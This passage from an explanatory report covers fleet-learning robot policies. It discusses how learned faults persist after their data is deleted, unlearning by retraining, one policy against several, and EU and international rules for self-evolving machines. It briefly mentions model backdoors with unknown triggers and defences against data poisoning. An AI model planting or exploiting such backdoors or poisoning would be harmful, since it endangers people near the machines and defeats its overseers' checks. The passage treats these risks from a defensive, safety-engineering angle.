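Deleting a recording prevents future training runs from using it, but doesn't change a policy that has already learned from it. Suppose a policy has a single number, the time it waits before closing the lid, and training sets this to the average of ten robots' habits. Nine robots wait 2 seconds and one doesn't wait at all, so the policy waits 1.8 seconds. It will still wait 1.8 seconds after someone deletes the tenth robot's recordings.

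In this simple case, engineers can calculate the correction:

(10 × 1.8 − 0) / 9 = 2 seconds

The effect of a bad example cannot simply be deleted from a trained neural network. Each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, so leaving out one early example would have changed every step after it. Engineers call the removal of learned material from a model *unlearning*. The most reliable method is to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the bad data and repeat the training without that data.

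Even this can fail if later recordings show the same habit. Once version 12 reached the whole fleet, robots at every site began closing lids too early, and operators labelled many of those episodes successes. If engineers delete only the first site's recordings, the retrained policy can learn the habit again from the other sites' recordings. They could delete everything recorded since version 12, but they would also lose any useful skills the robots had learned since then. Searching the recordings for early lid closings would save more of the data, but this only works for a habit the engineers can describe.

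Further training on safe examples takes less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may suppress the unwanted behaviour only in the situations those examples cover. It is also hard to check whether the behaviour is gone, especially if it comes from a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

Training separate policies on separate groups of robots limits how much retraining is needed when one site's data turns out to be bad. The groups that Fang and colleagues used to resist poisoning would have this benefit too. With five groups, engineers would have to retrain only the policy that learned from the bad site, provided the groups had not exchanged recordings.

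### One policy or several

Using several policies limits how many robots a single fault can reach, but each policy needs its own tests. Suppose a company can run 30,000 test episodes per release. With one policy, a clean result puts the unsafe rate below one in 10,000, or at most ten unsafe events a day in a fleet that completes 100,000 episodes a day. With four policies, each gets only 7,500 tests, and a clean result puts its unsafe rate below four in 10,000.

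Each policy would then control a quarter of the fleet and complete 25,000 episodes a day, so a policy at this limit would also cause ten unsafe events a day. A fault in one policy would affect fewer robots, but the weaker test would exactly cancel out that benefit. If all four policies were at their limits, the fleet could have 40 unsafe events a day.

Using several policies still has a practical advantage when something goes wrong. Operators can take one out of service while the others keep working, and a difference in accident rates between robots running different policies can reveal a fault.

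It may be cheaper to keep one well-tested policy, an older version in reserve, and a simple safety controller that doesn't use machine learning. The controller can't pick up faulty behavior from the training data, and engineers don't need to retest it whenever the policy changes.

### What the rules require after sale

The main European rules for robots as machines are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a description that would fit many robots that keep learning. Several of its requirements would help with a shared fault:

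| Requirement | How it could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale, the manufacturer assesses foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution | The manufacturer has to think about later learning | Habits that nobody foresaw |
| A self-evolving machine stays within its defined task and movement space | Limits what a bad lesson can make it do | Harm within that space |
| It is possible to correct a self-evolving machine at all times | Supports rollback | How to remove the lesson from shared data |
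| Connecting another device, even remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation | Could cover an update server or another robot | How to judge what the machine learns from that device |
| A log of safety software versions is available for five years after each upload | Shows which version was installed | Which robots' recordings shaped it |

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. In principle this covers version 12, but the manufacturer would have to recognise the danger before it could prevent the change.

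A change made to a robot after sale can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it then generally takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. But the definition covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not plan and that create or increase a risk requiring certain new protective measures. Planned updates from a learning fleet would probably fall outside it. Much would then depend on the assessment before sale, which would have to cover the risk that behaviour learned at one site could spread to all the others.

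The manufacturer must also assess machines together if they work as an "integral whole". This would probably cover robots that assemble a car together, but not 1,000 robots that pack phones separately and share only a policy.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body has to assess six categories of machinery, one of which is safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Draft minutes from the EU's Machinery Expert Group, MEG (2026), confirm that manufacturers can't simply declare that machinery in these categories meets the requirements. A learned packing policy with a conventional force limiter might avoid this assessment, because the limiter provides the safety function. That would give manufacturers a good reason to keep hard limits separate from learning, but it could also mean that no outside body has to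 test updates to the policy.

Much of the practical guidance is unfinished. In April 2026, the Commission had not yet published its first decision on harmonised standards, which manufacturers can follow to show that they comply. Its guide to the Regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, and only draft chapters were available in October, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. The company also reports that four industry associations have asked to delay the rules on self-evolving safety functions.

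The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will lead to further requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removes machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements, but requires the Commission to add matching ones for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that learn after sale to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A fleet that retrains on its own quick lid closings has such a loop. The protection the new machinery rules give will depend on their wording and on whether they treat the packing policy as high-risk.

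The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025. It covers the robot and its workplace, including limits on contact with people, so it supports hard limits that work whatever the policy has learned. It has no specific procedure for approving a policy that changes because other robots have learned something.

Motor vehicles mostly fall outside the Machinery Regulation. In the EU and several other countries, manufacturers must follow UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. They have to keep track of software versions, identify which vehicles each update is for, and assess whether it affects systems that the authorities have approved. If a remote update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or enter a safe state. This protects against a faulty installation, but not against a driving policy that installs correctly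 and has learned a dangerous habit from other cars.
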